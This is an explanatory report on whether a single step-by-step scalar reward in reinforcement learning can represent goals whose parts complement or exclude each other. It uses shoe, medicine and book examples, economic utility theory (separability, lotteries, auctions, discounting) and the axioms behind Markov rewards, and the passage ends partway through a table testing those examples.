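# Whether a single scalar reward can represent goals whose parts complement or exclude one another

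## Bundles, preferences and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns to maximize the total reward. The task's designer chooses the rewards to express the goal. For example, a robot meant to collect empty drink cans might receive +1 for each can, and a chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

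The can robot is an easy case because a can is worth the same whatever else is in the bin. In many other goals, the value of one part depends on the others. A left shoe is of little use without the right one, two medicines may each relieve an illness but cancel each other's benefit when taken together, and a second copy of a book adds nothing to the first. In such cases people value the bundle, a combination of things that someone obtains together and judges as a whole. Economists have a theory of preferences over bundles, and reinforcement learning researchers have recently been proving which goals a reward can and cannot express. Both bear on whether numerical rewards given one step at a time can represent a goal whose parts affect each other's worth.

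### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis holds that rewards are enough for any goal. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. The chapter's notes say that the computer scientist Michael Littman suggested the idea, though researchers often credit it to Sutton alone. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), names both Sutton and Littman.

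Sutton and Barto state the hypothesis informally and support it with its record of use. They write that expressing goals as rewards might look limiting but has proved flexible in practice, and they include an exercise asking readers for clear exceptions. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argue that several natural classes of task cannot be expressed by any scalar reward of the usual kind. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than whether the hypothesis is simply true or false.

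### An agent in a corridor

In a small example, an agent walks down a corridor past two rooms, each holding one object that it can take or leave. Each run, called an *episode*, ends after the second room, and the next starts from the entrance. The *state* is the information the agent bases its choice on, here the room number, and the *actions* are taking and leaving. A *policy* is a rule for how the agent acts in each state, such as "take in room 1, leave in room 2". A policy may also involve chance, such as taking an object with probability 0.3. Without chance, two rooms and two actions allow four policies, each of which yields a different bundle: neither object, only the first, only the second, or both.

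The *history* is the sequence of what the agent has observed and done: room 1, take, room 2, leave. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. In the corridor, such a reward is a table with four entries, one for taking and one for leaving in each room.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often *discount* later rewards: they count the next reward in full, multiply the one after it by a number γ between 0 and 1, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in room 2 adds 0.9 to the return calculated from room 1. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task never ends. Sutton and Barto recommend the undiscounted sum for tasks that break into episodes, and that sum is enough for the corridor.

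The designer partly chooses how much information the state includes. Sutton and Barto require a state to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. The room number is enough to predict movement, because room 2 follows room 1 whatever the agent did there. But it is not enough to predict reward if the value of the second object depends on whether the agent already carries the first.

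### What the hypothesis assumes

This reading of the hypothesis roughly follows Bowling and colleagues, who take "goals and purposes" to mean preferences. Given any two histories, or any two gambles over histories, the person with the goal either prefers one or is indifferent. In the corridor, if only the objects matter, a goal is a ranking of the four bundles and of gambles among them. The hypothesis is then that for every such preference, some reward ranks policies in the same order. On this reading, a reward has no meaning of its own. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7, for example, acquires a meaning only through the preference it refers to.

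The *expected value* is the average over chance, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the door of room 2 sticks half the time. An agent that tries to take both objects then gets both in half of its episodes and only the first in the rest, and under the hypothesis, its policy's score is the average of the two results. This average can't be computed from a ranking of the outcomes alone. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If the numbers only have to rank sure outcomes, any numbers in the same order will do. If their averages must also rank gambles, only the zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely.

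The *cumulative sum* is the return, with or without discounting. Goals about combinations challenge this part of the hypothesis in particular, because a sum does not show which rewards occurred together.

A *scalar signal* is a single number, whereas states and actions can be long lists. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that should balance safety, punctuality and energy use, which its designer may not be able to combine into one number. This worry about having several objectives differs from the worry about sums, and a goal can raise either one without the other.

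### Shoes, medicines and books

From here on, this report uses three small examples, one for each way two objects can interact. In each, having neither object is worth 0.

| Example | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right shoe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Two medicines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Two copies of a book | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

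The shoes show *complementarity*, since having one raises the value of the other. The medicines show *exclusion*, since each is good alone but adding the second makes the outcome worse, here as bad as no treatment. The books show *redundancy*, since once you have one copy, the other adds nothing.

The last column holds the *interaction term*,

u(both) − u(first only) − u(second only) + u(neither).

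For the shoes this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, for the medicines 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and for the books 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The term equals what the second object adds for someone who has the first, u(both) − u(first only), minus what it adds for someone who has neither, u(second only) − u(neither). If the two amounts are equal, the term is zero and the objects' values add. Adding a constant to the utility function doesn't change the term, and changing the unit rescales it without changing its sign.

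Other fields use the same quantity. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses an index from cooperative game theory to measure how two features of a machine-learning model combine. When there are only two features, the index reduces to this formula. The paper labels positive values complementary and negative ones redundant.

Economists also have a familiar name for a positive term. Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg (2005), in *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions*, call items complements when a set is worth more than its members separately, and they also use a pair of shoes as an example. Their commercial example is a mobile phone operator that may value licences in two adjacent cities at more than the sum of their separate values, because customers like to roam between the cities. Endriss (2008), in *Combinatorial Auctions*, calls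 items substitutes when a set is worth less than the sum.

An agent should treat the medicines and the books differently, but the words "redundant" and "substitutes" don't distinguish them. Someone who owns the book has no reason to refuse a free second copy, while someone who has taken one medicine has good reason to refuse the other. The size of the interaction term captures this difference. The second object would be worth 1 on its own in both cases, so a term of −1 means the second copy adds nothing, and a term of −2 means the second medicine is a loss.

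### Why separate values fail

Suppose the first object is given a value a and the second a value b. Having neither then scores 0 and having both scores a + b. This is *additive separability*, in which the value of a bundle is the sum of a separate value for each part. No choice of a and b matches the amounts in the table, because an additive score always has an interaction term of zero. An additive score also cannot put the four bundles in the right order, which is an easier task.

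- Shoes: one shoe ranks level with none, so a = 0 and b = 0.
  Then a + b = 0, and the pair also ranks level with nothing, when it should rank above.
- Medicines: each alone ranks above nothing, so a > 0 and b > 0.
  Then a + b > 0, although both together should rank level with nothing.
- Books: each copy alone ranks above nothing, so a > 0 and b > 0.
  Then a + b > a, although two copies should rank level with one.

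The argument for the shoes and the books depends on exact ties, which are rare in real preferences. If a single shoe is worth 0.1, the order from worst to best becomes nothing, either shoe, the pair, and a = b = 1 reproduces it even though the interaction term is still large, at 0.8. The same happens if a second copy of the book is worth a little because one can lend it out. The medicine example does not depend on ties. Suppose both medicines together are slightly better than no treatment, at 0.1. Either medicine alone still ranks above the two combined, which requires a + b < a and hence b < 0, but b must be positive for the second medicine to beat nothing.

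A ranking of sure outcomes can therefore hide an interaction. Chambers and Echenique (2009) prove in *Supermodularity and preferences* that many preferences for which more is never worse can be represented by a utility function with no negative interaction anywhere, so the order alone often doesn't determine the interaction term.

An additive score that ranks bundles correctly can still misrank gambles, which an agent that maximises expected value has to weigh. Suppose again that each shoe alone is worth 0.1 and the pair is worth 1. A 40 per cent chance of the pair is then worth 0.4, which is better than the 0.1 from one shoe for certain. But if the agent used additive scores of 1 for each shoe and 2 for the pair, it would choose the single shoe, which scores 1 against 0.8 for the gamble. Rescaling does not help, because any additive score that ranks the two shoes equally makes each worth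 half the pair.

### One number, or a sum of numbers

Discussions of whether a single reward is enough often fail to distinguish whether one number can rank the outcomes from whether a sum of step-by-step numbers can. One number per bundle is enough for all three examples, as the table shows by listing such numbers, but a sum is often not enough when each term ignores what the agent obtained before.

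Giving each bundle its own number requires 2^m numbers for m objects. Cramton and colleagues call it impractical to ask bidders in an auction for that many values unless m is small. Ten objects form 1,024 bundles and twenty form more than a million, whereas valuing each object separately would take only ten or twenty numbers. If objects interact only in pairs, m objects need m(m + 1)/2 numbers, according to Pelegrina and colleagues, which is 55 for ten objects.

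The proviso about ignoring what came before is essential, because without it a sum of rewards can always match the utilities. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward at each step can be the resulting change in utility. Adding these changes cancels the intermediate utilities, so the return is the utility of the final outcome minus that of the starting point. In the corridor, an agent that takes both shoes receives 0 and then 1. With the medicines it receives 1 and then −1, and with the books 1 and then 0. The totals of 1, 0 and 1 equal the utilities of the three pairs.

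But look at what the recipe pays for taking the object in room 2:

| Example | Agent carries the first object | Agent carries nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Medicines | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Books | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The difference is again the interaction term. A Markov reward whose state is the room number has a single value for taking the object in room 2, so it cannot assign two different rewards there. Bowling and colleagues add that the recipe in general requires complete memory of the history, which a limited agent or observer may not have. They also note that a Markov reward exists only for preferences that satisfy one axiom beyond the usual ones for expected utility.

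Designers of rewards still mostly use sums. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a method for building a reward out of several terms and fitting their weights to people's choices. It assumes a weighted sum, on the reasonable grounds that weighted sums are easy to compute with and interpret, and that the geometry the method uses to narrow down the weights works only for them. Anything nonlinear has to go into the terms themselves, which can include interactions. For instance, adding a term for "took both medicines", with a weight of −2, fixes the medicine example, but the designer has to think of adding it. If the only terms are "took the first" and "took the second", no weights fit a patient who prefers either medicine to nothing and either one alone to both.

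## How economics represents goods that interact

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that one utility function can represent any preference over bundles that is complete, transitive and continuous. A preference is *complete* if, for any two bundles, the person either prefers one or considers them equally good. It is *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. It is *continuous* if small enough changes in the amounts never overturn a strict preference. None of these conditions concerns how goods combine, so the theorem covers complements as well as unrelated goods.

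With finitely many bundles, continuity doesn't matter, because one can rank the bundles and number them from the bottom. It matters when amounts vary smoothly. Suppose a hospital ranks treatments by safety and looks at cost only to break exact ties. This ranking is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words this way, by the first letter and then the second. A utility function for it would need a separate interval of numbers for each level of safety, running from the most expensive treatment at that level to the cheapest. The intervals couldn't overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval contained. But all the fractions can be put in a list, and the levels of safety between 0 and 1 are too numerous to list. There are therefore too few fractions for every level to have its own, and no utility function can represent the ranking.

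Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, uses lexicographic orders as examples of preferences that no utility function represents. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that a list of numbers can represent such preferences if one compares the lists in dictionary order. So a single number can fail to represent preferences when one good takes absolute priority over another.

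### The shapes of indifference curves

Economists usually draw a person's preferences over two goods as *indifference curves*, with the amounts x and y of the two goods on the axes. Each curve joins the bundles that the person finds equally good. The table gives four standard formulas for utility u(x, y) in their simplest form. The last column gives the interaction term for going from one unit to two of each good, which is u(2,2) − u(2,1) − u(1,2) + u(1,1).

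| Name | Utility | Indifference curves | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x + y | Parallel straight lines | 0 |
| Cobb-Douglas | xy | Smooth curves that bend towards the origin | +1 |
| Leontief | the smaller of x and y | L-shapes | +1 |
| Maximum | the larger of x and y | Reversed L-shapes | −1 |

The linear form suits potatoes from two farms, which a cook will swap at a fixed rate however many of each are in the kitchen. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, the rate depends on how much of each good a person has, so someone with plenty of x and little y will give up a lot of x for a bit more y. The Leontief form suits left and right shoes, which are useful only in pairs. Five left shoes and three right ones make three pairs, and a sixth left shoe adds nothing. The maximum suits two films showing at the same time, since a person can watch only one and will choose the better.

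The linear, product, minimum and maximum forms all belong to one family, ((xʳ + yʳ)/2)^(1/r), up to a change of scale. Setting r = 1 gives the linear form. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches the square root of xy, which ranks bundles the same way xy does. The formula approaches the minimum of x and y as r goes to negative infinity, and the maximum as r goes to infinity.

### When the utility function is a sum

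Whether a utility function can also be a sum depends on *preferential independence*. A group of goods is preferentially independent if a person's ranking of amounts of those goods does not depend on the amounts of everything else. Fishburn describes a diner whose preferences fail this condition. From worst to best, the diner ranks chicken on both nights, steak on both nights, chicken tonight then steak tomorrow, and steak tonight then chicken tomorrow. The diner's choice for tonight therefore depends on tomorrow's meal, because the diner prefers whichever dish is not coming tomorrow. As with the two medicines, adding separate values for tonight's and tomorrow's meals cannot produce this order.

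With two goods, independence is necessary for a sum but not sufficient. Another of Fishburn's examples, with cups of tea and biscuits in place of bare numbers, has these utilities:

| | 1 biscuit | 3 biscuits | 5 biscuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cup | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 cups | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| 3 cups | 6 | 36 | 258 |

More tea is better whatever the number of biscuits, and more biscuits are better whatever the amount of tea, so each good is preferentially independent of the other. But these preferences can't be represented by adding a value for the tea to a value for the biscuits. Suppose they could, and let t₂ be the value of two cups, b₁ the value of one biscuit, and so on. Two cups with one biscuit tie with one cup and three biscuits, so t₂ + b₁ = t₁ + b₃. One cup with five biscuits ties with three cups and one biscuit, so t₁ + b₅ = t₃ + b₁. Adding the equations and cancelling gives t₂ + b₅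 = t₃ + b₃, so two cups with five biscuits should tie with three cups and three biscuits. But their utilities are 42 and 36.

The requirement that two such ties imply the third is called the *Thomsen condition*, after the geometer Gerhard Thomsen. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983; first published in 1960) starts from Thomsen's geometry. A graph of two goods has three families of curves: vertical lines, horizontal lines and indifference curves. A preference has an additive utility function if stretching the two axes can turn its indifference curves into parallel straight lines. Debreu proved that for two goods in smoothly varying amounts, any continuous preference that satisfies independence and the Thomsen condition has an additive utility function.

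With three or more goods that affect the preference, independence alone is enough, as long as it holds for every group of goods. The third good can be used to compare changes in the other two. Suppose the tea drinker also cares about money, and £1 exactly makes up for having one cup instead of two. The drinker starts with two cups and five biscuits and trades the second cup for £1. One cup with five biscuits ties with three cups and one biscuit, however much money the drinker has, so the drinker can swap to three cups, one biscuit and £1. Going from one biscuit to three was worth as much as the second cup, so it is also worth £1. Trading the £1 for two more biscuits leaves three cups and three biscuits. The drinker is indifferent at every step, so the tie that failed in the table, between this bundle and the original two cups and five biscuits, must now hold.

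Fishburn's version of Debreu's proof uses the extra goods in much this way, starting with trades small enough for those goods to balance. The extra goods must therefore be finely adjustable. Gonzales gives an example in which independence does not imply the Thomsen condition because only two of the components are "solvable", meaning roughly that one can adjust them to produce an exact tie.

Testing whether preferences can be represented by a sum is harder when goods come only in whole units. For finite sets of bundles, Fishburn's conditions involve comparing ever longer exchanges, in which both sides contain the same amounts of each good in different combinations. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes observed in 1958 that no fixed length of exchange is enough for every finite set. In practice, Fishburn advises searching for bundles that break the conditions. Another approach is to write a person's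 stated preferences as inequalities between sums and check whether any values satisfy them all.

### Overlapping groups

One way to represent goods that interact is to group them, value each group as a whole and add up the values. This works if no good belongs to two groups. But in 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman proved a theorem that greatly restricts what overlapping groups can represent.

Gorman calls a preferentially independent group of goods *separable*. A car and a bicycle are not separable for a commuter who prefers the car when there is petrol and the bicycle when there is none. A dinner guest's preferences over food and wine might not depend on the music, and their preferences over wine and music might not depend on the food. Gorman's theorem then implies that food, wine and music are each separable, and so is the pair of food and music. Since every group is now separable, Debreu's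 theorem for three goods implies that the utility function can be written as a sum of one term for each good. The guest's preferences therefore can't include a clash between a particular wine and a particular dish, even though food and wine were in the same group. For ten goods that all matter, nine separable pairs that overlap in a chain are enough to guarantee that utility can be written as a sum.

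Whether goods count as separable can depend on how ties are treated. In the strict version of separability that Gorman used, both preferences and ties must stay the same when the other goods change. A looser version forbids only reversals, so a strict preference may become a tie. The shoes satisfy the looser version but not the strict one, because a right shoe is valuable with a left one and harmless without it. The medicines fail both. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which Gorman's theorem fails under the looser version. *On separability* recovers a similar theorem by requiring that the goods the groups share, and the goods they do not share, make some difference whatever else the person has. The recovered theorem does not cover cases like the shoes, because a right shoe makes no difference to someone without a left one.

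### Why risk changes the answer

The Cobb-Douglas utility xy has a positive interaction term, but a sum can rank bundles in the same order. If both amounts are positive, taking logarithms turns xy into log x + log y without changing the order of any two bundles. The other members of the family above can also be replaced by sums, using xʳ + yʳ for positive r and −(xʳ + yʳ) for negative r. Only the minimum and the maximum cannot. Sums can therefore represent most of the indifference curves that economists draw for complements, as long as every outcome is certain.

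Lotteries separate the two formulas. Suppose a person may end up with 1 or 4 units of each good, and compare two lotteries:

- an even chance of (1, 1) or (4, 4)
- an even chance of (1, 4) or (4, 1)

The lottery over matched amounts has an expected utility of (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5 under xy, and the lottery over mixed amounts has 4. Both have an expected utility of log 4 under log x + log y. The two utility functions rank sure bundles in the same order, but xy ranks the matched lottery higher while log x + log y ranks the two lotteries equally.

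In both lotteries, each good taken separately has an even chance of being 1 or 4. Fishburn proves that expected utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each good, exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each good the same probabilities. Later writers call this condition *additive independence*. If every combination of amounts is possible, it is enough to check even-chance lotteries. Fishburn gives an example about income over two years. One gamble offers an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The other gives $5,000 in one year and $100,000 in the other, with an even chance of either order. Fishburn suspects that many people would prefer the second gamble because it rules out two poor years, but an additive utility function would make them indifferent.

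The same test works on the shoes. Suppose one lottery gives both shoes or neither, with equal chances, and another gives only the left or only the right, also with equal chances. The chance of getting each shoe is one half in both lotteries, but only the first can produce a pair.

| Example | Both or neither | One or the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Medicines | 0 | 1 | −1 |
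| Books | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The expected utilities of the two lotteries always differ by half the interaction term, so a person's choice between them shows the term's sign without anyone having to assign a number to a bundle. If some combinations are impossible, comparing even-chance lotteries can fail to detect an interaction. In one of Fishburn's exercises, only six combinations are possible, and no two different even-chance lotteries over them give the same probabilities for each good taken separately, yet the utility function can still be non-additive.

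Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made use of a weaker condition in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). *Utility independence* requires that a person's ranking of lotteries over some of the goods does not depend on the fixed amounts of the rest. It allows the strength of a preference to change with the other goods, though not its direction. For two goods that are utility independent of each other, the utility function takes the form

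u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K k₁k₂u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1, k₁ and k₂ are weights, and K sets the strength of the interaction. If K is zero, the utility is additive. If it is not, multiplying by K and adding 1 gives the product (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂), which is why the form is called multiplicative. Suppose each shoe alone is worth 0.1 and the pair 1. Then both weights are 0.1, and 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01K = 1, so K = 80. The last term contributes 0.8 to the value of the pair, which is exactly the interaction term.

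With more goods, the product has one factor for each good but still only one K. This requires far fewer numbers than giving each combination of goods its own interaction term, but it gives every pair of goods an interaction of the same sign, so one K cannot represent both the shoes and the books. The medicines violate utility independence, the assumption behind the form, because taking the first medicine reverses the person's attitude to the second. Setting both weights to 1 and K to −2 still reproduces their four utilities, but utility independence then gives no reason to extend the formula to other amounts.

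### Goods that come in whole units

Auction theorists work with indivisible items and usually measure the value of a bundle in money. They call a valuation *supermodular* if the interaction term for any two items is never negative, whatever else the person holds, and *submodular* if it is never positive. The valuation of the shoes is supermodular, and the valuations of the books and the medicines are submodular. A valuation that is both supermodular and submodular is additive.

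Prices raise the question of sums again, because a buyer of several items pays the sum of their separate prices. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that such prices can clear a market, so that every buyer gets a bundle they most want and nothing is left over, if the items are *gross substitutes*. Items are gross substitutes when raising the price of one never reduces a buyer's demand for another. The shoes violate this condition. If each shoe costs 0.4, someone who values the pair at 1 buys both. If the left shoe rises to 0.7, the pair costs 1.1, and the buyer stops buying the right shoe too, though its price has not changed.

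Every gross-substitutes valuation is submodular, but with three items a submodular valuation can violate the gross-substitutes condition. Suppose a buyer values each of two armchairs at 40 and the pair at 80. A sofa is worth 66 alone and 75 with one armchair, and all three pieces are worth 80. If the armchairs are priced at 9 and 10 and the sofa at 6, the buyer does best by buying both armchairs, for a gain of 61. If the price of the first armchair rises to 50, the buyer switches to the sofa alone and gives up the second armchair too, because the armchairs together compete with the sofa even though they don't interact directly.

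Jagadeesan and Teytelboym (2024), in *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods*, give an example with complements in which no pair of prices clears the market. Claude has one apple and one banana to sell. Lex will pay $1 for the two together and nothing for either alone, while Vincent will pay $1 for either fruit but wants only one. For Lex to buy both, the prices must add up to at most $1, so at least one fruit costs 50 cents or less, and Vincent would want it. If Vincent buys one instead, nobody will pay for the other, so its price must be zero. Vincent would then switch to the free fruit unless both were free, and if both were free, Lex would want them too.

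This failure arises because one buyer treats the fruits as complements and the other treats them as substitutes. Prices can also fail when no buyer treats any two goods as substitutes. With a coconut added, three buyers might each want a different pair of fruits and be willing to pay up to $1 for it. Only one buyer can have a pair. If that buyer gets the apple and the banana, the coconut is left over and must be free. The other two buyers will stay away only if the apple and the banana each cost at least $1, so together they cost at least $2, which is more than their buyer will pay.

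Jagadeesan and Teytelboym trace such failures to bundles. If a shop sells apples and bananas only as a package, someone who wants just a banana buys the package and resells the apple. If coconuts become more expensive, demand for bananas falls, so fewer people resell apples and market demand for apples rises. Coconuts and apples now act as substitutes as well as complements. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym propose the condition that any two relevant bundles, including ones with an option to sell, must be substitutes for everyone or complements for everyone. They prove that this condition is sufficient for market-clearing prices when each buyer wants at most one unit of each good, and essentially necessary. Classifying individual goods as substitutes or complements isn't enough, because the classification can change when a seller repackages them.

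An auctioneer can avoid single-item prices by letting people bid on bundles. The computer scientist Noam Nisan analysed languages for such bids. In the OR language, a bidder submits several bundles with a price for each, and the auctioneer may accept any of them that do not share an item. In the XOR language, the auctioneer may accept at most one. A bidder who values the shoes only as a pair can submit a single bid on the pair. A bidder who wants just one copy of the book needs XOR, because two separate OR bids of 1 would commit them to paying 2 if the auctioneer accepted both.

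Neither language can describe the medicines, because both assume that bidders can throw away what they do not want. Under that assumption, someone who would pay 1 for either medicine alone should also pay 1 for both. This is reasonable while the person can still choose which medicine to take, but not after they have swallowed both.

XOR bids can describe any valuation in which adding items never lowers a bundle's value, but some descriptions are very long. If ten items have separate values that add up, ten OR bids are enough, whereas XOR needs a bid for each of the 1,023 non-empty bundles. Other languages can shorten some descriptions, but no language can keep them all short. For example, suppose there are 20 items, and every bundle of fewer than ten is worth 0 and every bundle of more than ten is worth 1. Each of the 184,756 bundles of exactly ten can be worth 0 or 1, independently of the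 others, without an added item ever lowering the value. In any language, some of these valuations therefore take at least 184,756 binary digits to describe. For n items, the length needed in the worst case grows almost as fast as the number of bundles, 2ⁿ. Compact formulas such as sums and products avoid this only by ruling out most valuations.

### Preferences over time

An economist can treat consumption in each period as a separate good, so that a programme of consumption over time is a single bundle. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over infinite programmes. Besides continuity and some technical assumptions, Koopmans had two main postulates. *Stationarity* means that if two programmes have the same consumption in the first period, removing that period and moving the rest one period earlier does not change their order. The absence of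 intertemporal complementarity means that the ranking of options for today's consumption does not depend on what is consumed later, nor does the ranking of future programmes depend on what is consumed today.

These postulates do not yet produce a sum. They lead to a utility that one can calculate recursively, by combining the utility of today's consumption with the utility of the whole future through a fixed rule. As Magill and Nishimura (1984), in *Impatience and Accumulation*, note, this class of preferences is broader than the additive one. To get a sum, Koopmans also required the ranking of the first two periods, taken together, to be independent of the rest. By stationarity the same then holds for periods two and three, periods three and four, and so on. These pairs overlap, and the reasoning about overlapping groups gives a separate term for each period. Since moving everything by one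 period must not change the order, each term has to be the previous one multiplied by a constant γ. The result is

u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …,

the same form as a discounted return in reinforcement learning. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* points out that the utility of a whole programme only has to rank programmes, while the sizes of the utilities within the sum matter because one adds them.

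Fishburn derives a similar formula for lotteries from three conditions, including the indifference between matching lotteries that the income example puts in doubt. Fishburn says it is doubtful in most situations that the conditions are reasonable, and in an exercise asks the reader to imagine a situation where any of them seems reasonable. Economists nonetheless used additive utility for decades. In a survey of recursive utility, Becker and Boyd attribute the dominance of additive utility to its mathematical simplicity and write that researchers set aside its economic plausibility.

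Habits and durable goods are two of the main reasons economists drop the assumption of independence between periods. Suppose utility is the square root of the amount a person effectively enjoys. Someone with no habit who goes from 9 units to 25 gains 5 − 3 = 2. If past comfort has made the first 9 units feel like nothing, the effective amounts are 0 and 16, and the same increase gains 4. A habit therefore makes consumption in neighbouring periods complementary, while a durable good makes purchases in neighbouring periods substitutes. Sixteen units of new clothing are worth 4 to someone with an empty wardrobe, but only 5 − 3 = 2 to someone who still has 9 units from last year. Under a plain discounted sum, earlier consumption would not change the gain in either case.

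Recursive utility can represent some interactions between consumption at different times. Epstein (1983) extends Koopmans's approach to lotteries, and in the resulting formula today's consumption can change how heavily a person discounts everything later. But Epstein still assumes that the ranking of futures is independent of the past, so the formula cannot represent a case where a patient should take one medicine tomorrow only if they did not take the other today.

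Fishburn describes another halfway form, a sum in which each term covers two neighbouring periods. It requires a person to be indifferent between two lotteries only when they give the same probabilities for every pair of neighbouring periods. This form can represent the diner who dislikes eating the same meal twice in a row, but representing a habit that builds up over years would require terms that cover many periods. Economists usually handle long habits and durable goods by making each period's utility depend on both current consumption and a stock, such as the strength of the habit or the clothes in the wardrobe. The utilities can then be added across periods, because each one already accounts for earlier consumption.

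## Why adding up step-by-step rewards removes interactions

Suppose an agent fills a bag from a shelf of left shoes and a shelf of right shoes. It receives a fixed reward a for each left shoe and b for each right shoe, whatever is already in the bag. If it ends with x left shoes and y right shoes, its return without discounting is

ax + by.

The return is linear in the counts, so the agent treats left and right shoes as what economists call *perfect substitutes*, like the potatoes from two farms. With a = 2 and b = 1, a left shoe is worth two right shoes to the agent, whether its bag is empty or already holds nine left shoes.

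If the bag has room for ten shoes, no positive values of a and b make five pairs the single best choice. Five pairs score 5a + 5b, which is the average of 10a for ten left shoes and 10b for ten right shoes, so they can't score higher than both. If a = b, five pairs tie with every other full bag, including ten left shoes.

Fixed rewards also rule out satiation, which an additively separable utility function allows. For example, utility might be the square root of the number of apples plus the square root of the number of pears. The first apple adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, so someone with these preferences would rather have five of each fruit than ten apples. A fixed reward per apple cannot fall in this way. If we count the first and second apples as two separate goods, like the two copies of the book, their interaction term is √2 − 1 − 1 + 0, or about −0.59, and fixed rewards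 force it to zero. Fixed rewards can't represent a goal such as "bring two apples" for the same reason, since a reward that makes the second apple worth taking makes the third worth taking too.

When each good earns a fixed reward, the expected return depends only on the expected number of each good, so chance doesn't create interactions between goods. For example, an agent with a fixed reward per meal is indifferent between five meals for certain and a coin toss between ten meals and none. Ordinary discounting doesn't create interactions either, because it multiplies the reward for a pick-up by a factor that depends on when it happens and not on what else the agent has.

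### The five axioms behind a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues found exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent if the discount may vary. They divide each history into *transitions*, each made up of an observation and the action the agent then took. Let t·h be the history that starts with transition t and continues with h. Bowling and colleagues prove that a person's ranking of gambles over histories satisfies five axioms exactly when some utility function gives the empty history 0, ranks gambles by their expected utility, and obeys

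u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here r(t) is the reward for transition t, and γ(t) is a discount from 0 to 1 that can vary between transitions. For three transitions the equation gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). This is the plain sum of rewards if every γ(t) is 1, and the usual discounted return if they all equal the same number below 1. A γ(t) of 0 removes all later rewards, as the end of an episode does. The revised version of the paper links to a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

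The first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that they hold exactly when a person ranks gambles by expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a separate Lean proof of their theorem. Completeness and transitivity mean the same for gambles as they did for bundles. *Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If one shoe is worth 0.1 and the pair is worth 1, a single shoe is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the pair.

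The fourth axiom, *independence*, means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change their order. In Bowling and colleagues' example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. Despite its name, the axiom allows goods to interact, because the coin toss never gives both the apple and the chocolate, so how well they go together doesn't matter. The preferences in the shoes, medicines and books examples all satisfy the first four axioms, because each example has a utility for every bundle and we can rank gambles by their expected utility.

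Interactions run into trouble with the fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that putting a given transition in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor, whatever the futures are:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. One gamble gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The other gives t·B with the same probability and A otherwise. When γ(t) is 1, both gambles have even odds, and the person must not mind whether the transition comes before A or B.

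In the corridor, let t be taking the first object, A taking the second and B leaving the second. With γ(t) = 1, the first gamble gives both objects or neither, and the second gives only the first object or only the second. We used these same lotteries to find the sign of the interaction term. An undiscounted Markov reward therefore requires indifference between the two gambles, which Fishburn found to be equivalent to an additive utility.

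The theorem follows from setting B to the empty history in the axiom. Then u(B) = 0 and t·B = t, so u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). This is the equation above, with u(t) as the reward.

### Testing the three examples

Suppose the agent observes only the room number, and each history is worth whatever bundle the agent collects in it. Applying the equation to an agent that takes both objects gives

u(both) = u(first only) + γ × u(second only),

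where γ is the discount for taking the first object.

| Example | Equation | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 1 = 0 + γ × 0 | None works |
| Medicines | 0 = 1 + γ × 1 | −1 |
| Books | 1 = 1 + γ × 1 | 0 |

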